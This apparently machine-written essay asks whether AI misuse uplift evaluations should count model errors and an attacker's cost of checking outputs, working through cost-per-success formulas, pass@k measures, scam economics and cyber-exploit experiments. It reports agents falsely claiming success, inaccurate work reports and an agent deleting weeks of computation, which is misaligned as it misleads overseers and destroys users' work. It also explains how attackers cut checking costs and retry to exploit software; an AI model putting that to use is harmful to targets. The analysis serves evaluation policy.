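# Should misuse uplift evaluations account for model errors and the attacker's cost of checking outputs?

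## What misuse uplift evaluations measure and why errors matter

A misuse uplift evaluation tests how much an AI model helps someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Developers and governments use the results to decide who may have access to a model and under what protections. Models also make mistakes, which can make more work for an attacker. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who used the company's Claude model to run most of an operation. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made data up, so the hackers had to check its results, and Anthropic called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". It is unclear how much of an obstacle remains a year later, given headlines such as Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test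 in five hours* (2026) and, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### Uplift, and over what

Uplift is how much more a person can do, or how much less time, money or effort they need, with an AI model than with only the tools they would otherwise use. A model that correctly answers a dangerous question therefore provides no uplift if a search engine gives the same answer in the same time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing people's performance with the model by their performance without it, so a result of 5 means they did five times as well with the model. If people can do nothing without the model, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning in its own right.

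A model's errors reduce uplift only to the extent that they are more frequent, or harder to catch, than errors in the sources the attacker would otherwise have used. Those sources include manuals, forums, and perhaps a hired hacker or an acquaintance with a biology degree, and all of them are sometimes wrong. A hired helper can bluff or misremember, so the attacker has to check that work too. A model that gets a fifth of its answers wrong may be a poor substitute for a competent accomplice but a large improvement on an anonymous forum.

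Researchers do not agree on which alternative to compare the model against. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such experiments and heard of comparison groups that had only basic internet search, and of others that could consult human experts. The same model will show less uplift against the second group. The alternative also changes over time. As freely available models improve and ordinary software adds AI features, the tools people would otherwise use come to include earlier AI models. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, because each new model can seem only slightly better than the last while absolute ability keeps increasing.

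*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the neutral term "treatment effect" over "uplift" because "uplift" presupposes improvement, while access to AI can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. In a misuse evaluation, for example, a novice who follows a confident but wrong instruction from a model could make less progress than they would have with a textbook.

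In the cases so far, the model advises and a person does the work. Autonomous misuse is harmful activity that a person starts and a model carries out with little or no human guidance at each step. The comparison is still with what that person could have done alone, but errors have different consequences. A person taking a model's advice may notice a mistake before acting on it, whereas a model acting by itself bases its next steps on the mistake.

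### Three kinds of evaluation

The cheapest kind of evaluation is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions whose answers are marked by a program or a grader. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes two from biology. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on research skills such as interpreting figures, and the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 scenario questions that PhD-level virologists wrote about practical laboratory know-how. These tests give a clear error rate, and anyone can rerun them on the next model. But an attacker, unlike the evaluator, has no answer key. Someone who receives five answers, one of them wrong, has to work out which one it is, and the score doesn't measure how hard that would be.

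In another kind of evaluation, the model works alone as an agent, running programs, reading their output and deciding what to do next. Cybersecurity researchers often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Unlike question benchmarks, such tests can show whether a model recovers from its mistakes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reported in February 2026 that agents typically succeeded on the first try or not at all, and rarely fixed an approach that had failed. Newer models perform much better.

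*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of ordinary, harmless work, gives a better picture of how errors develop. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each of 2,518 recorded runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. Agents that made such a mistake went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs. In the software and computer-use runs, one wrong step made the next roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. The usual pass-or-fail score records none of this, and it also depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. Zhang asks whether the best of 5 or the best of 100 attempts better matches a given attacker's time and money.

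Human uplift studies compare people working with a model to similar people working without it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports one such study, run at the research institute RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants were given a set of cybersecurity challenges, and half of the participants had access to models such as OpenAI's GPT-5. Most of the differences between the two groups were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest full attack, access to AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and that of technically trained participants by 5.

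This is the only design in which someone bears the consequences of the model's errors. A participant who follows bad advice loses time, and that loss affects the result. But other factors affect the result too. Half of the AI users in the RAND trial met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. A completion rate cannot separate the time they lost to refusals from the time they lost to wrong answers. Skill with AI also matters, including skill at interpreting a model's output. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete newcomer to gain little at first and much more after six months of practice. These factors make it sensible to observe and document how participants use the system as well as score them, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends.

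Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing people alone, the model alone, and the two together on the same tasks. For errors, the most relevant comparison is between the model alone and the two together, because it gives some idea of what human judgment adds. They also criticize red-teaming, a common exercise in which experts try to get harmful output from a model. It usually ends once the output appears, so nobody learns whether the output would have worked.

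### Four kinds of failure

An error rate, whether for a single step or a whole task, lumps together failures that cost an attacker very different amounts.

Some failures are visible to the user. For example, an airline's chatbot tells a customer that it cannot change a booking and transfers the call to a person. The customer has lost a few minutes but knows that the booking has not been changed.

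A false success report is a model's claim to have succeeded when it has not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes a shop's AI agent that tells a customer "your return request has been submitted" when no return exists. Advani compared what agents told customers with database records across 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and claimed success in 616 of those. The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% to 79% depending on the model. For someone who has to act on the claims, the share of apparent successes that were false is more useful. It was about one in 14, since 8,146 conversations did succeed.

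Other flaws appear only later. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The project passed its test, but the agent had deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, losing weeks of computation. Checking the finished project would not have revealed the loss.

Some errors don't affect the result. For example, a coding agent might repair a fault but give the wrong reason for it in its summary, and the repair would still work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) covers this possibility, in which the task succeeds but the report is inaccurate. An evaluator who counts every false statement as a failure will overestimate how much the model's errors hinder an attacker.

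The boundaries between these kinds of error depend partly on when someone checks the output. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of people's complaints about AI agents, describes a user who later discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. The error would have counted as a false report if the user had checked immediately, but it became a hidden flaw because they didn't.

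### Checking cost

Checking cost, also called verification cost in the literature, is the time, money, skill and exposure to detection involved in finding out whether an output works. Economists have started to treat it as a separate expense. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who hands a task to AI bears the expense of using the AI and of checking the result, and redoes the task if the check finds an error. An attacker has the same expenses and also risks being noticed while checking. For example, trying a stolen password on a live system can set off an alarm.

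According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), slow feedback and scarce expertise raise the cost of checking, and together they can make it uneconomic even where it is technically possible. The same error rate could then be a nuisance in one field and crippling in another. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern among AI agents. After a first mistake, software-engineering agents overlooked the error in their own reasoning 76% of the time, yet solved the task in 72% of cases, because failing tests and error messages revealed what they had missed. Computer-use agents noticed their mistakes more often but had much poorer feedback to work from, and solved the task in only 19% of cases.

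Advani's results are consistent with this. False success made up 45% of failures in the airline conversations and 47% in retail, but 3% in telecom, where a simulated customer could independently check the state of the system. Telecom was the only setting with such a check, and Advani does not claim that the check caused the difference.

An attacker could ask a second model to do the checking. Advani tried five models as judges on the customer-service conversations, with various instructions, and none did better than 65% at ranking a false success as more suspicious than a real one, where guessing gives 50%. They tended to treat a confident closing message as proof of success. A simple statistical classifier that Advani trained on labeled examples reached 83% on tasks that were not in its training data. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes and used it to choose among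 several runs of the same agent, which raised the success rate on one benchmark of computer tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. Checking can therefore get easier even when the underlying model makes as many mistakes as before.

### Capability thresholds and safeguards

Misuse uplift evaluations matter because decisions about safeguards and release depend on them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Zhang found that twelve developers had published policies with such thresholds as of April 2026. These policies are if-then commitments. For example, a model that crosses a lower threshold might be released only to verified users, and one that crosses a high threshold might not be released to the public at all, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos model. The thresholds can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*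 (2025) criticizes one developer for relying on "material uplift" without defining how much uplift is material.

Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse. They include refusals, classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, account monitoring and restricted access. They also include protecting the model's weights (its learned numbers), since anyone who copies them can run the model independently. Developers combine several safeguards because no single one has proved sufficient. When a developer publishes the weights, it permanently gives up monitoring and access control, and users can train the model not to refuse.

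Unreliability is not a safeguard in this sense, because developers did not add it deliberately and are working hard to remove it. Yet an evaluator who places a model below a threshold because it fails too often is relying on those failures much as they would rely on a safeguard. If the weights are public, the developer cannot recall the model, even if attackers later find easier ways to check its outputs.

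This leaves three questions. Does unreliability slow misuse, or do attackers overcome it by retrying and checking outputs with little effort? How much weight should uplift estimates give to errors and the human effort of catching them? And if error rates keep falling, should that alone lead to stricter safeguards, even when a new model has no more knowledge of weapons or hacking than the previous one?

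## How errors and checking costs set the price of a successful attack

Whether attackers can get past a model's errors by retrying depends on how much another attempt costs and how much it costs to find out which attempt worked. A short formula combines these two costs and shows that an error rate alone is a poor guide to what an attack costs.

### Cost per confirmed success

Suppose each attempt costs *a* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*. An attacker who keeps trying until one succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average, so a success costs an average of a/p dollars. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares language models on ordinary problems by this ratio, which becomes infinite when a model can never solve the problem. The ratio doesn't include the cost of checking which attempt worked.

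An attacker can start from the model's own report of how things went. Let *s* be the share of real successes that the model reports as successes, and *f* the share of failures that it also reports as successes. Let *v* be the cost of a check. An attacker who checks only the reported successes pays *a* for every attempt and *v* whenever the model reports success, which happens with probability ps + (1 − p)f. Each attempt yields a confirmed success with probability ps. Dividing the average spending per attempt by that probability gives:

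cost per confirmed success = a/(ps) + v/PPV, where PPV = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Positive predictive value (PPV), a term from medical testing, here means the share of reported successes that are real. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the check is always right, but both assumptions fail in ways that matter later.

In a hypothetical case, an attempt costs $5, a check costs $50, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The model reports every real success, but it also reports 30% of its failures as successes. About 27% of the reported successes are real, so the attacker makes an average of 3.7 checks to find each real one.

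| Case | Attempts | Checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (p = 0.1, f = 0.3, v = $50) | $50 | $185 | $235 |
| Success rate rises to 0.5 | $10 | $65 | $75 |
| No false success reports (f = 0) | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| A check costs $0.10 | $50 | $0.37 | about $50 |
| The model never fails (p = 1) | $5 | $50 | $55 |

Raising the success rate from 10% to 50% saves $160. Cutting the price of a check to ten cents saves $185, although the model still fails nine times out of ten. Cheaper checks can therefore save the attacker more than a lower error rate. Even a model that never failed would cost $55 per confirmed success if the attacker still paid $50 per check. If the model failed nine times out of ten but reported every failure, the cost would fall to $100. An attacker who ignored the reports and checked every output would pay $550, so even a rather unreliable report saves money.

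When attempts are the expensive part instead, the success rate matters more than the cost of checking. With $50 attempts and $5 checks, the same error-prone model costs about $519 per confirmed success. Free checks would save less than $19, while a 50% success rate would bring the total down to about $107. It is therefore useful to know whether attempts or checks account for most of an attack's cost. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery with AI, similarly finds that the capacity to verify limits the rate of discovery in research when verifying a candidate costs far more than generating one.

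Published cost figures often include only the attempts. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) argues for comparing attacking and defending agents by what they achieve per dollar, and found that success on a set of capture-the-flag challenges rose steadily with spending on model tokens. Counting only tokens is reasonable for a capture-the-flag exercise, where the hidden text proves the break-in, but it would understate the cost of an attack whose results somebody has to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls for including failed attempts, recovery and review effort in the cost per success, even for ordinary work.

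Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on its cost relative to the value of a success. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) gives the expected payoff of an attack as the probability of success times the value of the target, minus the cost. In the invented case, a target worth $100 is not worth attacking at $235 per success, but it is at $75 or $50. A lower cost per success makes less valuable targets worth attacking.

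Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that a model's unreliability does little to protect those targets. They reason that if 1% or 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model imagined a vulnerability, the attacker loses only 1% or 10% of the value. Takings would fall by that share, but profit would fall by a larger one. A criminal who spends $90 to take in $100 earns nothing once a tenth of the takings disappears. The argument also assumes that failures are fairly rare and cost little to discover.

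One of their own estimates sets the cost of human filtering at zero. They had language models and conventional software search an old company's email archive for passwords. A language model found about twice as many as the conventional software, and more than 95% of what it flagged was real (its PPV), compared with just under 70% for the software. Someone paying for checks would need about 1.05 checks per real password with the language model and more than 1.4 with the conventional software. So in this case, the more capable tool's results were also cheaper to check.

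### Tasks with many steps

The *p* in the formula refers to a whole task, and most attacks take many steps, so a small gain in accuracy per step can raise *p* a lot. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes a 20-step task with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the probability is about 82%.

Catching errors works nearly as well as avoiding them. Suppose the agent gets 5% of steps wrong, a check catches 80% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the agent redoes each rejected step until it passes. Out of 100 tries at a step, 95 are right, 4 are wrong and caught, and 1 is wrong and slips through. About 99% of accepted results (95 of 96) are therefore right. The agent completes the 20-step task about 81% of the time, which is about as often as an agent with a 1% error rate and no check. Redoing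 the rejected steps raises the average number of tries from 20 to about 21.

The checks cost more than the extra try. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that checking every step of a coding agent's work multiplied the total cost by 3.0 to 3.9 when the agent's own model did the checking, and by 2.1 to 2.3 when a small separate model did it.

An attacker can check less often than at every step. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate how much work it takes to check every *k* steps and return to the last confirmed point when a check finds an error. Longer intervals require fewer checks but lose more work when an error occurs. When errors are rare and checks take fairly little work, the best interval is close to the square root of c/e, where *c* is the work per check, measured in steps, and *e* is the error rate per step. They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using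 a 16-step chain of arithmetic in which the model erred on about 4.9% of steps. As the work per check rose from 1 to 4 to 16 model calls, the interval that took the least total work, of those they tested, rose from 4 to 8 to 16 steps.

Without checks, 51 of 100 such chains came out right. Checking every four steps raised that to 99 of 100 but took about 25 model calls instead of 16. The improvement was well worth the extra calls, but it came from a task where a short program could recognize an error perfectly. The agent must also be able to go back and undo an error, which is possible when editing a file with a saved copy but not after sending a message to a suspicious employee.

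### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Both 20-step calculations assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this is roughly true of real agents. He used data from METR, a research organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long a human would need. On METR's 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, success rates fell with task length roughly as they would if the agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human.

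A constant chance of failure gives each agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the half-life is *h*, the success rate on a task of length *t* is 0.5^(t/h), and doubling the length squares the success rate. The agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its half-life. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third of that length, and 99% only on tasks about a seventieth of it.

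*Agent economics: a BOTEC on feasibility*, a back-of-the-envelope calculation posted on a forum, combines this model with the cost of running an agent. It finds that the agent's cost per success grows exponentially with task length, while the cost of a human worker grows in proportion to it. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour and costs $5 per hour of task. A one-hour task then costs $10 per success. An eight-hour task costs $40 per attempt and succeeds once in 256 attempts on average, so each success costs $10,240.

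This apparently strong protection against long attacks depends on the attacker learning about a failure only at the end, because the exponential growth in cost comes from having no usable checks along the way. If the attacker can check the work after every hour and resume from the last good point, each hour takes two tries on average. Even at $50 a check, the eight hours then cost $880. In Zhao and colleagues' formula, too, the cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps if the interval between checks is fixed.

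Ord withdrew the half-life model in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data with a more flexible curve found that the failure rate fell as a task went on for every AI model. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes that agents do worse than the half-life model predicts on short tasks and better on long ones. The long tasks matter more for misuse, because an attacker who can retry may accept a low success rate. Ord also warned that estimates of very reliable performance are uncertain, since two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ twentyfold for how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

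But a falling curve need not mean that agents get steadier as they work. Suppose an agent completes an hour of easy work 90% of the time and an hour of hard work 10% of the time, and half the tasks are of each type. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would complete 25% of two-hour tasks, but it completes 41%, since (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. The failure rate is constant within each task, but most hard tasks fail early, so the tasks that remain are mostly easy. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026, a different Zhao) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual curves cannot rule out this possibility, or even a failure rate that rises during a task.

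If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as a two-hour task once. Zhao compared the two in METR's records and found no model with clear evidence of a falling failure rate. In the older records, five leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, did better at completing a task twice than at completing one twice as long. This could be because errors build on each other or because long tasks are harder for agents per minute of human time. In the newer records, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and all these findings rest on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Settling the question would take experiments that stop the same task at several lengths.

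The more immediate problem for the 20-step calculation is that errors cluster. Rahman and colleagues found that one wrong step makes the next more likely to be wrong, and Zhao and colleagues saw error rates vary sharply from step to step even in their arithmetic chains. When errors cluster in a few bad runs, multiplying per-step rates underestimates success on the whole task. If all the errors fell in one run out of 20, an agent that gets 95% of steps right would complete 95% of tasks, not the 36% that multiplying gives. An evaluator who measured single steps and multiplied could judge a model to be much safer than it is.

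### One attempt, many attempts, every attempt

Three measures describe success over repeated attempts. For a task on which each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*:

- pass@1 = p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds
- pass^k = p^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, these come to 10%, 65% and one in ten billion.

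Pass@1 fits an attacker with one chance, such as someone trying a login that will lock after a failure. Pass@k fits an attacker who can try again from the same starting point and can recognize a success, such as someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer. Pass^k fits an attacker who needs the same thing to work every time, such as someone who leaves an agent to repeat a fraud unattended and would be caught after a single mistake. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because a business wants an agent that handles every customer correctly, whereas pass@k requires only one success.

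Evaluators estimate pass@k and pass^k from a limited number of recorded trials. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that putting the observed success rate into the pass@k formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. For *n* trials with *c* successes, the unbiased estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) for pass@k and C(c, k)/C(n, k) for pass^k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. With 2 successes in 20 trials, the unbiased estimate of pass@10 is 76%, while using the observed rate gives 65%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds that both unbiased estimates are valid only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones.

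A benchmark average also may not show how much retries would help. A pass@1 of 10% might mean that each task succeeds one time in ten, so that ten attempts would raise the success rate to 65%. It might also mean that one task in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, so that retries would add nothing. METR's records fall between these two cases. Zhao cites an analysis in which all of a model's runs at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Assuming independence therefore tends to overestimate the benefit of retrying the same task, although it tends to underestimate the success rate of a single run with many steps.

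With enough runs, it is easy to tell what kind of task one is dealing with. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times and counted a trial as a success only if the agent made exactly the required changes and no wrong ones. All three measures can be calculated for each task from such records, which also include some flaws that a simple pass-or-fail test would miss.

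An attacker who doesn't care which target they hit can give up on a difficult one and try another. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) studies this as a way to spend a fixed budget on harmless test questions. Over a range of budgets, resetting and moving on to other questions solved more of them than persisting with each one, even with a check that was sometimes wrong. Pass@k on a single target therefore understates what a fraudster with a million possible victims can do, and is more accurate for an attacker trying to break into one particular company.

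### When the check makes mistakes

Suppose the check is no longer always right, and accepts a failed attempt with probability *e*. The share of accepted outputs that work is then p/(p + (1 − p)e). This share doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so making more attempts raises the chance of getting an accepted output but not the chance that the output works. With e = 5%, 95% of accepted outputs work if half of all attempts succeed, 69% if a tenth do, and 17% if one in a hundred does.

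Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, demonstrated the effect with models that are now old. They had models write short programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the result. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the researchers set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even assuming that attempts cost nothing.

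They also found that the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts. The mix of problems explains this, even if each attempt is independent. The model solves easy problems within a few tries, so those still unsolved after a hundred are mostly hard, and an accepted answer to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) later confirmed the pattern in mathematical reasoning. Human experts re-marked answers that had passed an automatic check and found that a larger share were wrong on problems that had needed more attempts. Language models used as judges underestimated the share of wrong answers.

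An attacker can accept fewer wrong outputs by checking each output more than once. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao and colleagues show that each further independent check reduces the odds that an accepted output is wrong by the same factor. In the hardest case above, where one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a second check with the same 5% error rate would raise the share of accepted outputs that are good from 17% to 80%, and a third would raise it to about 99%. These gains require the checks to make different mistakes, and the same judge may repeat its misjudgment when asked again. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) includes this correlation in its method for dividing a budget between attempts and checks.

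How much this hinders an attacker depends on what happens after they accept a wrong output. A software company suffers when faulty code passes its tests and reaches customers, but a thief who tries a stolen password that doesn't work has usually lost only a few seconds. The limits that Stroebl and colleagues found apply most strongly when accepting a wrong output leads to a long or expensive next step.

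### Why scammers mention Nigeria

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines attacks in which following up on each potential victim takes a lot of work. Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, asked why people who lie about everything else in an email about a lost fortune would name the country that readers most associate with such scams. He answered that attackers also have false positives, in this case people who reply but back out before paying. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each person who replies takes hours of correspondence, and many of them never pay. An absurd email discourages everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends those hours on people who are likely to pay.

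In Herley's model, a share *d* of the population is viable, meaning that attacking one of them yields a net gain *G*. Attacking anyone else loses the cost of the attack, *C*. Attacking everybody is profitable only if d > C/(G + C). If 1% of people are viable, the gain has to exceed 99 times the cost of a wasted attack. Below that density the scammer must choose whom to attack, and choosing well gets harder as viable victims get rarer. In one of Herley's examples, a tenfold fall in the density of viable victims cuts the number of people successfully attacked about a thousandfold, because the scammer has to ignore most viable victims to avoid attacking the far more numerous people who aren't viable.

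A scammer can also run out of money before finding a single victim, even if the scheme is profitable on average. If each attack costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, a scammer who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all without a success. The scammer can't easily learn to choose better targets either, because that takes many examples of people who paid, and a scammer whose victims are rare has too few.

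Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley counted the emails scammers send but had no data on which ones succeed. Perhaps beginners copy a familiar format and mostly fail, while a smaller number of better emails earn most of the money. The objection weakens his explanation of the emails, but the arithmetic of wasted follow-up does not depend on that explanation.

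Using a language model to write the replies changes that calculation. Suppose a victim is worth $2,000 and following up a reply costs $20. Attacking everyone who replies is profitable if more than about one in a hundred of them is viable. If a model does the follow-up for two cents, one in a hundred thousand is enough. Herley treated free attacks, such as spam, as a special case in which the attacker has no reason to hold back. A ridiculous email then no longer saves money by driving away doubtful readers, and a more plausible one would catch more of the people who might pay. Carlini and colleagues expect a similar change across cybercrime. Attackers have had to choose between crude attacks on many people and tailored attacks on a few, but language models let them tailor attacks to many.

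The follow-up is still not entirely free. Herley pointed out that criminals steal credentials by the million, but to empty the accounts they must recruit and manage people to move the money. If that step still takes human effort, a model that wrongly classifies a victim as ready to pay recreates the false positives at a later, more expensive stage. Herley also suggested that defenders could feed scammers plausible but worthless targets, as hobbyists already did by luring them into pointless conversations. This worked because the scammers' time was valuable. If a model writes the replies for two cents each, the fake victims would have to be convincing enough to reach a human.

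### Detection, delay and attempts that cannot be repeated

The cost formula does not account for the chance of getting caught. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) includes detection in a simple payoff model, where an attack is profitable only if the chance that defenders detect and block it is below 1 minus the ratio of cost to benefit. An attack that costs $235 and would yield $1,000 loses money on average if defenders block more than 76.5% of attacks.

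Retries make this worse for the attacker, because each failure is another chance to be noticed. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability *q* of alerting the defender and ending the attack. The attacker then succeeds before being stopped with probability p/(p + (1 − p)q). With q = 0.3, that is 27% for a model that succeeds on a tenth of its attempts and 77% for one that succeeds on half. A ten-cent check doesn't help if it comes after the failed attempt has alerted the defender. So where defenders can see failures, the error rate matters again, and a more reliable model is worth much more to an attacker than the cost formula implies.

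Delay is harder to express in dollars. Ten attempts take as long as one if they run in parallel, but ten times as long if they must run one after another. Checks also take longer if they must all wait for the same scarce expert. During the delay, the owner of a vulnerable system may repair it. An attacker with plenty of money and a deadline may therefore care more about how many rounds of attempts and checks must run in sequence than about their price.

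Some attempts cannot be repeated. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) distinguish settings that an attacker can reset from settings where earlier attempts have lasting effects. A program on the attacker's own machine can be restored after each try, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures, and a website may block the address that an attack came from. In the second kind of setting, they allow the attacker one attempt, so pass@1 is the relevant measure and the attacker cannot make the 1/p retries in the cost formula. The attacker can still practice on a copy of the target, where failures are private and checks are safe, before making the live attempt. How much that helps depends on how closely the copy matches the real system.

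## How attackers can check AI output in cyberattacks

Hackers can often test directly whether an attempt worked, for example by trying a password on an account. A program can run such a test in seconds, and if the target is a copy on the attacker's own computer, nobody else sees the failures. A model's errors should therefore hinder attackers less in hacking than in most other fields. The evidence supports this for finding and exploiting flaws in software that anyone can download, but much less so for operating inside someone else's network.

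### What a machine can check

Wei and colleagues argue that cybersecurity problems usually have a strong check on solutions, because success means gaining access or obtaining information that the target was supposed to keep hidden. For example, if an attempt to break a code produces readable text, the method worked.

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes a check of this kind. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, asked agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). They targeted a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. QuickJS could not open a network connection in his setup, so in some of the tests a connection proved that the exploit worked, without anyone reading the agent's explanation. The agents produced more than 40 working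 exploits across six scenarios, mostly in under an hour each. An Opus run that used its full allowance cost about $30. The hardest task took GPT-5.2 about three hours and $50, or closer to $150 counting the other runs Heelan had going at the same time.

Other things an attacker wants to know have no such test. A program can confirm that it copied 10,000 files, but not that any of them is worth stealing. Someone who knows the business has to review the files, or the attacker has to use a second model, which also makes mistakes.

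A program also cannot easily confirm that an intrusion went unnoticed. Defenders who do not react may have missed the intrusion, or they may be watching quietly to learn more. The attacker may not discover that they were detected until they lose access, when it is too late to correct the mistake.

A successful test also proves only that an exploit works on the machine where it ran, and other machines have different software versions and settings. Heelan made some of his tests harder by forbidding exploits that relied on details specific to one machine, but nobody can test every configuration in use. The puzzles that Wei and colleagues used have perfect checks, but a whole intrusion does not, so their claim that cybersecurity tasks have perfect checks is too strong.

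### What $36 of computing bought

Wei and colleagues also argue that a successful attack can pay for a great deal of computing, since ransomware alone brings attackers more than a billion dollars a year. Attackers who can reliably check a model's output can use that computing to succeed more often, by discarding failed attempts and learning from what worked. Testing the model as released would then underestimate what a determined attacker could do with it.

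How much an attacker can gain this way depends on whether the setting is resettable, meaning that each attempt can start afresh. In a non-resettable setting, such as a login page that locks accounts, the agent also cannot undo a mistake partway through an attempt, so giving it more time may not help.

The researchers tested five ways to improve an agent without a stronger model or human hints:

- run the agent again until an attempt passes the check
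- let each attempt continue for longer
- have the model revise its instructions after a failure, using the record of what went wrong
- train the model further on its own successful attempts at practice problems
- have the model redesign the software around it, which governs how it plans and uses tools, and keep the version that does best in practice

Attackers can rerun the agent and revise its instructions after a failure only if the setting can be reset. They can train the agent further and redesign it before the attack, so these methods can also help against a target that allows only one attempt.

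The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a fairly small coding model from 2024 whose weights anyone can download. The main tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles from a competition for high school students. The researchers removed ten faulty puzzles from a set of 100, then used 54 for practice and 36 for the test. The unimproved agent solved an average of 58% of the test puzzles in a single attempt. The researchers then allowed each method eight hours on one H100, an AI chip, which cost less than $36. The score rose from 58% to over 81%, or about eight more of the 36 puzzles.

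Revising the instructions worked best, even though the budget allowed at most 15 rounds of revision, compared with 33 plain retries. Training on just 33 successful attempts also helped the model solve puzzles it had not seen. Longer training made its solutions more similar, so additional attempts helped less.

The comparison favors the improved agent, because the 0.58 is based on single attempts, while the higher score treats a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. Part of the gain therefore comes from retrying. An attacker with one chance at a live system can't retry, and the researchers did find larger gains in the resettable setting. They recommend assessing the two settings separately and adding attempts until the score levels off.

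The experiment tested a small, older model on student puzzles. It shows that when the check is perfect, an attacker with a little money and no special skill can turn many failures into successes, which is good reason to treat a single-attempt score on such tasks as a minimum. It cannot show how much a current model would gain. Newer agents can break into entire simulated company networks, and a model that already solves 90% of a set of puzzles can raise its score by at most a ninth. The puzzles also had no defenders, and each was sure to have a solution, whereas someone searching real software for flaws doesn't know whether there are any to find. But the researchers left out help that a real attacker could use, such as web searches or a person who reads the failed attempts and suggests a different approach.

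### False reports in the search for software flaws

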